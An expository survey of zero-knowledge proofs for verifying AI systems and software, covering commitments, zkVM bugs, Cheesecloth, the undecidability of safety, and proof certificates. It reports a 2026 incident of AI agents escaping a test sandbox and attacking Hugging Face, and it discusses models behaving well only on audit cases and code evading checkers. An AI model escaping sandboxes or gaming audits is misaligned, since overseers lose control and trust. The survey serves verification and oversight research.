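# Zero-knowledge proofs about AI systems: what a proof about fixed code shows about the system that is running

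## What a zero-knowledge proof about an AI system says

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret data that make it true. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. Its first large use was in cryptocurrencies, to show that a payment was valid without revealing who had paid whom. Researchers have since applied it to machine learning.

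A company that sells access to a language model usually keeps the model's weights secret (the weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model responds). Customers, auditors and regulators want to know things about the model that they could normally learn only by looking inside it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict between laws that demand transparency and companies' need to protect their assets, and proposes zero-knowledge proofs as a way to resolve it. The proofs solve only part of the problem. A proof concerns a precise mathematical statement, usually about a file, but people who use an AI system want to know about the service that is answering them, and what is true of the file may not be true of the service.

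### Provers, verifiers and what they exchange

The prover makes the proof, and the verifier checks it. They first agree on a relation, a fixed test that takes a public statement *x* and a secret witness *w* and returns yes or no. An accepted proof convinces the verifier that the prover holds some *w* such that *x* and *w* together pass the test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that uses a model to approve or deny claims. An auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate, but the company does not want to hand it over. In this example, the statement consists of the auditor's test cases and a required accuracy, and the witness is the model.

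A proof system of this kind needs completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. Completeness means that an honest prover with a valid witness always convinces the verifier. Soundness means that a cheating prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that a valid witness exists. Auditing systems usually require a stronger version of soundness, called knowledge soundness, under which acceptance shows that the prover has a valid witness. Knowing only that a witness exists can tell the verifier very little, as the example below shows.

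A proof can be sound without being zero-knowledge. *Sable* (2026) presents a system that produces such proofs to check the output of language models. Each proof reveals a small part of the weights, and a secret model would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

### A model with two weights

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) writes this as *a* = φ(Σ *wᵢaᵢ*). A neural network consists of many neurons, with the outputs of some used as inputs to others. A minimal model might have one neuron, two secret weights (3, 5), and a φ that returns its input unchanged. If a customer sends the input (2, 1), the model computes 3 × 2 + 5 × 1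 and returns 11.

The company now wants to convince the customer that 11 is the right answer without showing the weights. The statement is "input (2, 1), output 11", the witness is a pair of weights, and the test is a single equation:

2*w₁* + *w₂* = 11

The pair (3, 5) passes. So does (4, 3), since 8 + 3 is also 11, and so do (5, 1), (0, 11) and every other pair on the same line. A proof of this statement therefore shows that the company knows some pair that fits, but nothing about the company's model. Knowledge soundness does not help, because anyone can find such a pair.

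What helps is a commitment. Before any customer asks anything, the company picks a random number *r* and publishes a short value *c* = Commit((3, 5); *r*). A commitment scheme has to be hiding, so that *c* gives away nothing about the weights, and binding, so that the company cannot feasibly open the same *c* to a different pair later on. (The random number is there for the sake of hiding. Without it, a curious customer could compute the commitment for every small pair until one matched.) The statement now includes *c*, the witness now includes *r*, and the test has two parts:

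Commit((*w₁*, *w₂*); *r*) = *c*  and  2*w₁* + *w₂* = 11

The pair (4, 3) still satisfies the equation on the right but not the one on the left, so only (3, 5) satisfies both. The choice between them matters because they are different models. On the input (1, 1), the weights (3, 5) give 8 and (4, 3) give 7.

The company must publish *c* before it sees the customer's input. Otherwise, it could commit to whichever pair gave the most convenient answer. The commitment fixes which model the company is talking about, but it doesn't show whether that model is any good.

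The same example shows how narrow the zero-knowledge guarantee is. Suppose the customer also sends (1, 1) and gets back 8. The customer then has two equations in two unknowns and can solve them for the weights, (3, 5). The customer learns the weights from the outputs, even though neither proof leaked anything. Nobody can solve for billions of weights so easily, but the same limit applies. The guarantee covers only what the proof adds to the public statement, and that statement includes the output.

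### Circuits, virtual machines and what can go wrong in them

The toy equation uses only addition and multiplication, which proof systems handle well. For anything larger, the prover first has to translate the computation into a proof circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications on whole numbers that wrap around at some large prime. This is usually written *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*, where *C* is the circuit, *x* the public input, *w* the witness and *y* the public output. Other operations need a workaround. For example, many neural networks replace negative values with zero, and a circuit typically handles this by looking up each input and its output in a precomputed table.

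Weights are usually decimals, so the translation also rounds them. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the relative error at up to one part in a thousand with current tools, and note that the proof then concerns the rounded model, not the original.

Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one. The prover encodes the whole record of the computation as polynomials that must satisfy certain identities. A false record would break those identities at nearly every point, so the verifier can test just a handful of random points. Computer Architecture Today's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs* reports that the smallest proofs are 192 bytes and that producing a compact proof takes roughly 100,000 to a million times as long as running the program itself. Provers designed for one kind of neural network are far faster, but the computation required still explains why so many proofs about AI cover a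 small model, a sample of the computation or a single reply.

Writing a circuit by hand for each program is slow and error-prone. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, avoids this by proving that an ordinary compiled program ran correctly. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in four steps. The zkVM runs the program and records every intermediate state in a table, one row per instruction. A system of equations then constrains each row to follow the machine's rules (after an "add" instruction, for example, the result must equal the sum of the two inputs). The prover produces a short proof that all the equations hold, and the verifier checks the proof without running the program or seeing the table.

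A proof is reliable only if its equations are complete. Wen and colleagues describe a missing check in OpenVM, a widely used zkVM. An instruction carrying the number −1, which the machine stores in twelve bits as 4,095, could pass with 8,191 in its place, a value too large for twelve bits. A dishonest prover could have used this to prove an execution that never happened. The cryptography worked correctly, and the verifier would have accepted the proof because it satisfied every equation the developers had written. The testing tool that Wen and colleagues built found 14 previously unknown bugs across six leading zkVMs, all of which the developers have since fixed. When cryptographers call a proof system sound, they mean that an accepted proof satisfies the equations, so somebody has to check by other means that the equations describe the program.

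### The parts of an assistant in use

A two-weight model consists only of its weights, but a deployed AI assistant has many more parts, and several of them change from day to day. A fixed artifact is a file or bundle of files over which someone can compute a commitment. It captures some of the assistant's parts well and others hardly at all.

| Part | What it is | What a commitment to a fixed artifact covers |
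|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | The exact file, in one number format |
| Inference code | The program that turns weights and text into a reply | The code in the bundle, or a circuit that stands in for it |
| System prompt | Instructions that the company places before the user's text | The text, if the company puts it in the bundle |
| Tools | Search engines, code runners and other services that the model can call | Their descriptions, but not the results they return |
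| Memory | Earlier turns of the conversation and stored notes | A snapshot at most |
| Sampling settings | The rule for picking each next word, partly at random | The rule, and the random choices only if they follow from a committed key |
| Updates | Later changes to any of the parts above | Nothing, since a changed file needs a new commitment |
| Hardware | The chips on which all this runs | Nothing |

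A proof's designers choose how much of the table it covers. In the framework of Scaramuzza and colleagues, the bundle for checking a model's outputs consists of the compiled circuit, the rounded weights and the lookup tables. It includes no system prompt or memory. That is reasonable for their main example, a small network that computes credit risk scores, but for a chat assistant it would leave out much of what shapes the answer. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, defines a served model by a list of fourteen items, including the number formats, the hidden prompts, the sampling rule with its secret key, and the rule for when to stop writing. Even this proof does not cover whether what external tools return is true. *Sable* also specifies the served function down to the last bit, including sampling and stopping.

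The parts beyond the weights matter because a provider can save money on them without anyone noticing. Song lists the ways: sending a request to a smaller model when the servers are busy, storing the weights in a coarser number format, skipping layers, cutting off the earlier part of a long conversation, shortening the system prompt, allowing less reasoning, or returning an old answer to a similar question. A commitment to the weights alone would not reveal a changed prompt or a shortened conversation, because neither changes the weights. A user deals with a running instance, which is one execution on particular hardware, with whatever weights, prompts, tools and memory it has at that moment.

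### "The assistant answering you is program P, and P is safe"

Suppose that a company puts this sentence on its website, together with a commitment *c* to a program P and a zero-knowledge proof. P may be as large a bundle as one likes, with the weights, the code and the system prompt all inside. The sentence is short, but a user who wants to rely on it needs a yes to four separate questions:

1. Does the stated property capture what people mean by "safe"?
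2. Does P have that property?
3. Is P what is running now?
4. Did this reply come from that run?

To see which of these the proof bears on, it is enough to write out what it proves. Let S be the specification, a precise and checkable condition that the company offers as its meaning of "safe". The test is then:

Commit(P; *r*) = *c*  and  S(P) = yes

This formula contains a program, a random number, a commitment and a condition, but no server, date or reply. If the company replaced P with something else, every term in the formula would keep its value and the proof would still verify. Because the proof is equally valid whether or not P is running, it cannot be evidence that P is running. Nor can it be evidence that P produced the reply on the user's screen. Better cryptography would not change this, because the proof already fully establishes the statement it was built to prove.

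The formula contains S only as a given. If S requires that P never output a phone number, a proof can establish that P meets this condition, but P may still give dangerous medical advice. Writing a condition that deserves the word "safe" is hard for reasons that have little to do with proofs, and much of what people want from an AI system is hard to write as a condition at all. Luck and colleagues show that the problem arises even for a property as simple as accuracy. The insurance company's auditor cares about how the model treats claims it has not yet seen, but the proof covers the model's score on one particular list of cases, which doesn't establish how it will treat new ones.

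The remaining question is whether P has the stated property. The proof shows that it does, with the reservations already mentioned: the proof may concern a rounded version of P, and it is only as reliable as the equations it is based on. A proof about a file therefore answers at most this one question.

Luck and colleagues introduce commitments as the standard tool against "model switching", where a company passes an audit with one model and serves another. A commitment protects against switching only together with further proofs about the company's answers, because it restricts what the company can later prove but not what its servers do. After committing to (3, 5), the company in the toy example can still answer all its customers with (4, 3). On the input (1, 1), it returns 7 and can produce no valid proof for that answer under *c*, but it will be caught only if somebody asks for the proof.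 In the scheme that Luck and colleagues describe, each answer comes with its own proof that the committed model produced it.

Scaramuzza and colleagues call the missing step the deployment integrity gap and acknowledge that their own proofs do not close it. A dishonest company could keep committing to the audited bundle while running a different one, and it would have reasons to do so. For example, Anchuri and colleagues mention "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives its users a biased one. An honest company has a similar problem because outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one now being served, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

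A developer can also deceive an auditor without swapping the software. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent for software that behaves differently when someone is testing it. The engine software in Volkswagen's cars detected the conditions of a laboratory test and cut emissions for as long as the test lasted. Perfect evidence that customers' cars ran the tested software would have been correct but falsely reassuring, because the stated property covered emissions only during the test. An AI model that behaves well only on audit cases would pass its audit in the same way.

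Instance binding here means evidence that P is the program running now. This evidence has to come from outside the proof about the file. One possible source is remote attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software loaded on it. Scaramuzza and colleagues also suggest signed public logs of every time a server loads a model, or a running chain of hashes over all inputs and outputs, tied to the commitment. Each of these adds something new to trust or check.

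A proof of inference covers a single reply. It shows that a given output is what the committed model computes on a given input. FlashProve, the prototype that Anthropic describes in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), makes such proofs for replies from a large language model. A proof of inference does not show what is running, as the toy example illustrates. Suppose the server computes with (4, 3) and answers 11 to the input (2, 1). The company still has the committed weights (3, 5), which also give 11, so it can produce a valid proof under *c* for an answer that other weights computed. Song says explicitly that the proof in *FlashProve-Next* shows that the provider possesses a valid record of the computation, but does not show which processor did the work.

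This may not matter to a user who only wants the text. The user gets the answer that the committed model would have given, and Song argues that a provider saves nothing by reconstructing the computation afterwards, because that takes at least as much work as running the model honestly. It matters more when the assistant can also send emails, change files or store notes about its users. A proof about a reply doesn't cover what the assistant does between replies, so for those actions the user needs to know what is actually running.

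Suppose, finally, that the company supplies a proof that P meets S, an attestation from the server and a proof for each reply. These support the sentence on the website only if they are about the same P. The safety proof might cover the weights and the system prompt, while the attestation covers a disk image and the proof of inference covers a rounded copy of the weights, each with its own commitment. Someone then has to show that the three commitments belong to the same P, and show it again after every change. In the framework of Scaramuzza and colleagues, any change to the bundle invalidates all earlier proofs. If the system prompt is part of P and the company corrects a spelling mistake in it, the earlier proofs are about a program the company no longer runs.

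## Cheesecloth: proving that a program has a vulnerability, and why proving it has none is harder

A proof about fixed code is most useful when everyone has the code and agrees on the question, as can happen with security flaws in public software. If an analyst publishes the details of such a flaw, attackers can exploit it before a fix exists. But a vendor who is told privately may ignore the report, or play down the flaw to pay a smaller reward. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lets the analyst prove that the flaw exists without revealing where it is or what input triggers it.

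The statement has the form "I know an input that drives this public program into a forbidden state within T steps". Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x for s steps, has reached a forbidden state. The prover then shows knowledge of a secret x for which

Viol(P, x, T) = yes

The program, the number T and the definition of "forbidden" are public, and the input is the witness. The parties need no commitment to the program because both have it. The verifier also doesn't need to know what any server is running, since the claim is about a published version of the software. A server's operator still has to check whether it runs that version.

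### From source code to a circuit

Cheesecloth accepts programs in C, C++ and Rust. A standard compiler translates the source code into LLVM, an intermediate language that many compilers share. Cheesecloth then translates that into instructions for MicroRAM, an imaginary processor with 27 simple operations. Besides its registers and memory, MicroRAM has two flags. One marks the record of a run as invalid, and the other marks that a vulnerability has occurred. The circuit accepts only a valid record in which the vulnerability flag is set by the end.

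As in the zkVMs described earlier, the prover records every state of the run, and the circuit checks each step against the machine's rules. For memory, the prover supplies a list of all reads and writes, sorted by address and then by time. The circuit checks that each read returns the value last written to that address, and that the sorted list contains the same reads and writes as the run.

The main obstacle is the size of the circuit. The circuit for each step has to support every possible instruction, because revealing which instruction ran would show where the flaw is. Programs often begin by processing public data, such as their configuration. Cheesecloth lets both parties run that part openly, since it doesn't use the secret input, and start the proof from the resulting state. For the encryption library OpenSSL, this reduced the run to be proved from 25 million steps to 1.3 million.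 Cheesecloth also builds small circuits for certain stretches of code and hides the order in which the run passes through them. That made the circuit 41% smaller for the shortest test case, but only 6% smaller for OpenSSL.

### Defining a memory error and a leak

A memory error occurs when a program uses memory it should not. Cheesecloth tracks which memory is valid and can detect four kinds of error: accessing memory outside an allocated block, using a block after releasing it, releasing a block twice, and using memory the program never set up.

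An access outside a block may land in another valid block, where this method would miss it. Cheesecloth therefore lets the prover choose where the blocks go. This is legitimate because the flaw only has to occur in one possible run, but a dishonest prover could, for example, overlap two blocks, release one, and present a normal use of the other as an error. To prevent this, Cheesecloth divides memory in advance into separate regions whose sizes are powers of two, and it rejects any run that allocates a region twice without releasing it in between. The prover also commits at the start to the one secret address where the error will occur, so the circuit only has to track whether that address is valid.

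Leaks are harder to define. A program leaks if two runs that differ only in their secret inputs can produce different public outputs. A direct proof would need both runs in the circuit. Cheesecloth uses one run and labels each piece of data to show whose it is. Earlier labelling tools typically labelled everything computed from a secret, including the output of a function that returns "true" whatever the secret is. Such a label shows only that a program *may* leak, which is enough for a warning but not for a proof. Cheesecloth keeps a label only while the program copies the data unchanged, and otherwise marks the data as unknown. It therefore misses many real leaks but reports no false ones. For OpenSSL, using labels instead of a second run made the circuit 30.6% smaller.

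Somebody still has to say which data is secret. In the OpenSSL case, Cuéllar and colleagues added a few lines to the program to label each password with the connection it belongs to, and others to check whether data sent over one connection carries the label of another. The verifier must read these lines and agree that they describe a leak. Agreeing is easy here because hardly anyone would dispute that a server should not send one user's password to another.

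### Results on OpenSSL and FFmpeg

Cuéllar and colleagues tested the tool on three flaws that were already public and fixed. The best known is Heartbleed, discovered in 2014, which let outsiders read passwords and private keys from the memory of servers that used OpenSSL. The others were memory errors in FFmpeg, a video library that Chrome and Firefox use, and in GRIT, a small image converter.

| Program | Instructions in the program | Steps in the run | Multiplications in the circuit | Time | Data exchanged |
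|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 3,000 | 5,000 | 324 million | 2 min 42 s | 416 MB |
| FFmpeg | 24,000 | 79,000 | 8.4 billion | 1 h 10 min | 10 GB |
| OpenSSL | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 160 billion | 23 h 41 min | 203 GB |

These times come from a server with 128 processor cores, and the prover and verifier had to exchange messages throughout. (The paper also gives 37 hours and 460 GB for OpenSSL in one place, apparently from an earlier version.) That is a lot of computing, but a day of it is reasonable for a flaw as serious as Heartbleed.

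This method is impractical for much longer runs. *Introducing Cheesecloth*, published by Galois, where most of the tool's developers work, gives the example of a flaw that appears only after 10 trillion steps. The engineer James Parker estimates that checking those steps one by one would take tens or even hundreds of years. His team was working on a way to condense such runs by calculating with symbols instead of particular values. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces, so Cheesecloth is better suited to the ordinary software around a model than to the model itself.

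In the OpenSSL case, the verifier learns the limit of 1.3 million steps, the type of flaw, and that the leaked data moved only through copying, but not which function is at fault. Cuéllar and colleagues acknowledge that the statement being proved can itself reveal information, and call for a formal way to measure how much.

The verifier also has to trust a standard compiler, a C library, 19,000 lines of code that translate programs for MicroRAM and 10,000 lines that generate the circuit. A mistake in any of this code could lead the verifier to accept a proof of a flaw that the original program does not have. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines this risk for zkVMs. In one example, a compiler bug causes a program that should darken an image to return the original pixels. The proof is still valid because the faulty compiled program ran correctly. The paper also cites a forged withdrawal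 in September 2026 that cost the Payy protocol about $1.9 million. Payy's own circuit was correct, but the underlying proof system had a bug. The forged quantum-circuit proof discussed later also depended on faulty code.

Making the proof about the compiled program avoids the need to translate source code. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023) do this for real processors in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*. Their method doesn't need the source code and isn't limited to a few types of flaw, but their largest runs were much shorter than Cheesecloth's, at up to 51,000 processor cycles according to Cuéllar and colleagues.

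AI has made confirming reported flaws more urgent. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models found in open-source software. It publishes a hash of each finding as a commitment, but a hash does not show that the flaw is real. Security firms reviewed 6,376 candidates by hand and confirmed 94.2%. Anthropic describes this human review as the bottleneck. Many of the published flaws are memory errors, which a tool like Cheesecloth could in principle confirm automatically. Others, such as ways to bypass a login, would first need a precise definition of what counts as a violation.

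### From one input to every input

The analyst's claim is that some input causes a violation. A vendor would rather prove the opposite, that no input ever does:

for every input x and every number of steps s, Viol(P, x, s) = no

A single run can prove the analyst's claim that the program has a vulnerability, but not the vendor's claim that it has none. If the program reads only 64 bytes (512 bits), there are 2⁵¹² possible inputs, a number with 155 digits. A machine that had tested a billion billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them. Each test also stops after some number of steps, so it would miss a violation that comes later.

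Mathematicians can sometimes prove a claim about infinitely many cases without checking each one, so the vendor's task may be possible despite these numbers. But Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* why no general method can work for every program. They apply this classical result to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

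The terms in the title describe two forms of statement about a check that always finishes with a yes or a no. A Σ₁ statement says that *some* case passes the check, and a Π₁ statement says that *every* case does. (The subscript means that the statement has only one block of "some" or "every".) One passing case proves a Σ₁ statement. One failing case refutes a Π₁ statement, but no single passing case proves it. "This program has a vulnerability" is Σ₁, because anyone can check a given input and number of steps by running the program on that input for that many steps. "This program has no vulnerability" is Π₁.

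### Why no procedure can decide safety for all programs

The argument relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result about the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a procedure D always did this correctly. Someone could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to check whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input. If D outputs yes, G runs forever, and if D outputs no, G stops. When G receives its own code, it therefore does the opposite of D's output. D is wrong about G, so no such procedure exists.

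Kang and Kim make two assumptions to carry this over to safety:

- At least one program, Q, is unsafe.
- Simulating another machine before starting Q causes no violation, and if the simulation stops, Q's violation still occurs afterwards.

For any machine *e*, we can build a program P*ₑ* that simulates *e* and then behaves like Q if the simulation stops. P*ₑ* reaches Q, and is therefore unsafe, exactly when *e* stops. A procedure that could tell whether any given program is safe could therefore tell whether any given machine *e* stops, by examining P*ₑ*. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every machine, so the safety procedure cannot exist.

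Without the assumption that Q exists, the specification might forbid something that no program can do. All programs would then be safe, and a procedure that always answered "safe" would be correct. The assumption about the simulation excludes rules such as "no forbidden action in the first thousand steps". Under such a rule, a long simulation would delay Q's violation past the deadline, so P*ₑ* would be safe even if *e* stopped. Rules with a deadline are decidable, but that may be of little practical help. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that, for some programs, a checker that is always right must take about as long as running them up to the deadline.

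Kang and Kim argue directly from the halting problem, using the same construction that textbooks use to prove Rice's theorem. Rice's theorem says that no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of the function that a program computes. It does not apply directly here, because safety depends on what a program does while it runs. For example, two programs might both compute the sum of two numbers, but if one also sends a file to a stranger, only that one violates a rule against sending files.

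No method can eventually confirm every safe program without ever wrongly calling a program safe, even if it is allowed to run forever on unsafe ones. If such a method existed, anyone could run it alongside a search for violations. One of the two would always finish, which would decide whether the program is safe, and no method can decide that for every program. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026.

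Better AI does not remove the limit. Kang and Kim consider a system that proposes inputs, tests them and eventually stops. However good its proposals are, it will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. A more capable model finds more flaws in the same time, but its failure to find any still does not prove that there are none.

### Proofs for particular programs, and sandboxes

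The theorem shows that no single procedure gives the right answer for all programs, but it can still be possible to prove a particular program safe. For example, a program might start a counter at 0, add 2 at every step, and break a rule if the counter ever reached 7. The counter starts even and adding 2 keeps it even, so it never reaches 7, however long the program runs. "The counter is even" is an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Engineers have used proofs of this kind for real software, including an operating-system kernel and a compiler. The next section discusses certificates that make some safety claims provable in this way.

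How often the theorem matters in practice depends on the programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty was not typical and came from programs designed to cause it. That is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for code from an AI system that might be trying to get past a checker. Kang and Kim recommend designing a system so that it can be proved safe before deployment, because finding a proof for an existing system may be impossible.

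A change to a program can make it unsafe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) shows that, for systems that can rewrite themselves without restriction, no algorithm can always tell whether a safe version will still be safe after its next change. It may still be possible to prove that a particular change is safe, but each change needs its own proof.

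Real computers have limited memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2*ⁿ* states, and a checker could in principle go through them all. But with billions of bits, this is far less feasible than testing the 2⁵¹² inputs above.

A more practical response is to run the program in a sandbox, where a monitor blocks forbidden actions, so nobody has to prove anything about the program itself. As Kang and Kim point out, the sandbox works only if every route out passes through the monitor. If engineers can list all the routes, they can check each one, but they must also make sure that the list matches the real system. If they can't list them all, "no route avoids the monitor" is another Π₁ statement. The sandbox that failed in July 2026 had passed OpenAI's tests, but the agents got out through the software package service, which had limited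 internet access.

The claim is therefore about the monitor instead of the program. This can still be a large improvement. A monitor can be much smaller than an AI system, and its designers can write it with a proof in mind. If the proof covers any program that might run inside the sandbox, it also stays valid when the company replaces the AI model there. But the proof concerns a mathematical model of the sandbox. If the deployed sandbox has a connection that the mathematical model leaves out, as it would have done in July, the system can fail even though the proof is correct.

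### Why zero knowledge does not help with absence

A zero-knowledge proof needs a witness that someone can check in a finite time. In Cheesecloth, the witness is the input that triggers the flaw. The prover already has this input, and the cryptography only keeps it secret. A proof that a program has no flaws would need a different witness, something like an invariant together with a proof that it holds. A company can use zero knowledge to hide that witness, and the program as well, but it has to find the witness first without help from the cryptography. No choice of witness would work for every safe program, because that would give the kind of method that the halting problem rules out.

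A company could instead prove in zero knowledge that its program passed a billion secret tests, since the list of tests is finite and the company has it. But this proof, like the accuracy proof for the insurance company's model, would cover only the cases on the list.

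## Proving that a secret program meets a specification

To prove that a program never misbehaves, a vendor needs a certificate: a finite piece of evidence, such as an invariant and a proof that it holds, that settles the matter for every input. The proof circuit checks the certificate π against the specification S:

Commit(P; *r*) = *c*  and  Check(S, P, π) = yes

The witness now consists of P, *r* and π. If Check accepts only genuine certificates, an accepted proof shows that P meets S on all inputs. The prover proves a Σ₁ statement ("some certificate passes the check") instead of a Π₁ statement ("every run is safe"). Because of the halting problem, some safe programs still have no certificate.

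### A loop, an invariant and three checks

Suppose that a company lets an AI agent make payments, and that a small program limits the agent to a total of $10. The program stores two whole numbers, *spent* and *left*, which start at 0 and 10. It then repeats these steps forever:

1. Read the amount *a* that the agent wants to pay.
2. If *a* ≤ *left*, make the payment, add *a* to *spent* and subtract *a* from *left*.
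3. Otherwise, refuse.

The bad state is *spent* > 10, and the agent can send any sequence of requests, of any length.

The obvious approach is to show that no step can break the condition "*spent* ≤ 10". That fails. If *spent* were 10 and *left* were 5, the condition would hold, but a request for 5 would take *spent* to 15. The program never gets into that state, but the condition alone doesn't exclude it. A stronger invariant does:

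*spent* + *left* = 10  and  *left* ≥ 0

It has to pass three checks:

- It is true at the start, since 0 + 10 = 10 and 10 ≥ 0.
- Each step preserves it. If the program refuses, nothing changes. If it pays, the new sum is (*spent* + *a*) + (*left* − *a*), which is still 10, and *left* − *a* is not negative because the program pays only if *a* ≤ *left*.
- It excludes the bad state. *Spent* equals 10 − *left*, and *left* is at least 0, so *spent* is at most 10.

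Finding the invariant took some thought, but checking it takes a few lines of algebra. The four systems below rely on this difference and use cryptography only for the checking.

### Showing that a formula has no solution

Verification tools usually turn such checks into a search for a counterexample. They build a formula that describes a run in which something goes wrong, then try to show that the formula is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), meaning that no values make it true. *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) presents ZKUNSAT, a tool that proves a formula unsatisfiable without revealing the argument. It works on Boolean formulas, in which every variable is true or false.

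The certificate is a resolution proof. The formula is a list of clauses, each joining a few variables or their negations with "or". The resolution rule derives "A or B" from "A or *p*" and "B or not *p*", since *p* cannot be both true and false. If repeated use of the rule produces an empty clause, the formula has no solution.

The paper's example is a program that adds three one-bit numbers and skips any addition that would overflow. One clause, "*o₁* or *o₂*", means that the first or the second addition overflowed. The first could overflow only if the program carried out the addition and both numbers were 1, but the program's test rules out that combination. Three resolution steps derive "not *o₁*" from this, and a similar derivation gives "not *o₂*". Combining both with "*o₁* or *o₂*" leaves the empty clause.

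In ZKUNSAT, the program and the formula are public, and only the resolution proof is secret. This is useful to a firm that sells code analysis, because the proof could reveal how its tools work. The verifier checks that each clause follows from two earlier ones and that the last clause is empty. To reduce the computation this takes, ZKUNSAT represents each clause as a polynomial with one root for each literal. If one clause is part of another, its polynomial divides the other's, and the verifier can test this at a random point.

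ZKUNSAT verified several Linux and Windows device drivers in under five minutes each. But a Boolean formula has a fixed size and a loop may run forever, so the software that writes the formula copies out each loop a set number of times, between 6 and 26 in these tests. The proof covers only runs that stay within that limit, which for the payment program would be at most 26 requests.

An invariant removes this limit, but checking one usually requires arithmetic. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, extends the method to satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), where formulas combine Boolean logic with rules for particular subjects. It supports whole-number arithmetic that doesn't multiply variables together, and equations about functions whose code is unknown. The checks on the payment program can be written in these terms. For example, part of the second check is to show that "*a* ≤ *left*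 and *left* − *a* < 0" has no solution.

In one of the paper's examples, nobody has seen the code of a function *f*, and the prover knows only that *f*(−*x*) = −*f*(*x*). Another function calls *f* and converts the result to a 16-bit number. A 13-step certificate shows that this conversion always stops with an error if *f*(*a*) is below the 16-bit range.

The verifier checks that every step applies an agreed rule correctly. ZKSMT groups the steps by rule, because a general-purpose circuit would have to support every rule at every step. This grouping reveals how often each rule is used, but not the order. For comparison, Luick and colleagues also ran an ordinary proof checker inside Cheesecloth. A six-step proof took 1 hour 51 minutes there and two seconds in ZKSMT. ZKSMT needed a few seconds for most of the formulas they tested from Boogie, a widely used verification tool, and 39 seconds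 for the slowest. It does not yet support arrays, fixed-size machine numbers or formulas that contain "for all", all of which verification tools often use.

### Lean theorems with hidden proofs

Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lean can express nearly any mathematical argument, including induction. *zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) presents a system that lets someone prove in zero knowledge that they have a valid Lean proof of a public theorem.

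In Lean, a theorem is a type and its proof is an expression of that type, so checking a proof means checking the expression's type. The kernel does this by working through a tree of small inferences. In zkPi, the prover writes out the whole tree beforehand, and the circuit checks that each inference follows from the ones it depends on. This takes less computation than building the tree inside the circuit. The verifier sees the theorem, the axioms, certain definitions that the proof uses, and upper limits on the proof's size.

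The pigeonhole principle shows what the richer language adds. If *n* + 1 pigeons occupy *n* holes, some hole contains at least two. ZKUNSAT needs a separate formula for each *n*, and the resolution proofs grow exponentially with *n*. With zkPi, a single proof covers every *n* and takes about four minutes to produce.

zkPi can also show that a secret program meets a specification written as a Lean type. Laufer and colleagues define a type for functions that take a list and return its distinct elements, each exactly once. Any function of this type is correct by definition. The prover shows that an expression of this type exists without revealing the function or the argument for its correctness. zkPi took 25 minutes for this example.

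Laufer and colleagues tested zkPi on 2,000 theorems from two Lean libraries, allowing 30 minutes for each. It succeeded on 57.9% of those from the standard library and 14.1% of those from mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics. More than half of the mathlib theorems exhausted the machine's 64 GB of memory, and about a fifth used features of Lean that zkPi doesn't support.

Running a complete Lean checker inside a zkVM avoids the problem of missing features. The student project *microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this, but took 15 to 19 minutes for facts as simple as *n* + 0 = 0 + *n*, which Lean checks in about two milliseconds. Most of that time went into a final step that makes the proof short and hides the witness. This step would take the same amount of time for a larger theorem.

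### Model checking a secret system

Model checking means verifying all possible behaviour of a system that is described as a set of states and the transitions between them. In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) keep the system secret and publish the specification, the certificate and a commitment to the system.

Their specifications can require that something eventually happens, for example that a program never waits forever. An invariant alone can't prove this, because a program that is stuck may never enter a forbidden state. The certificate is therefore a ranking function, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. The verifier checks three things:

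- Every starting state has a finite value.
- No transition from a state with a finite value raises that value.
- Each transition that prolongs the unwanted behaviour, such as another moment of waiting, lowers it.

A non-negative whole number cannot keep decreasing forever, so the waiting must end. The first two checks establish that "the value is finite" is an invariant, as in the payment program.

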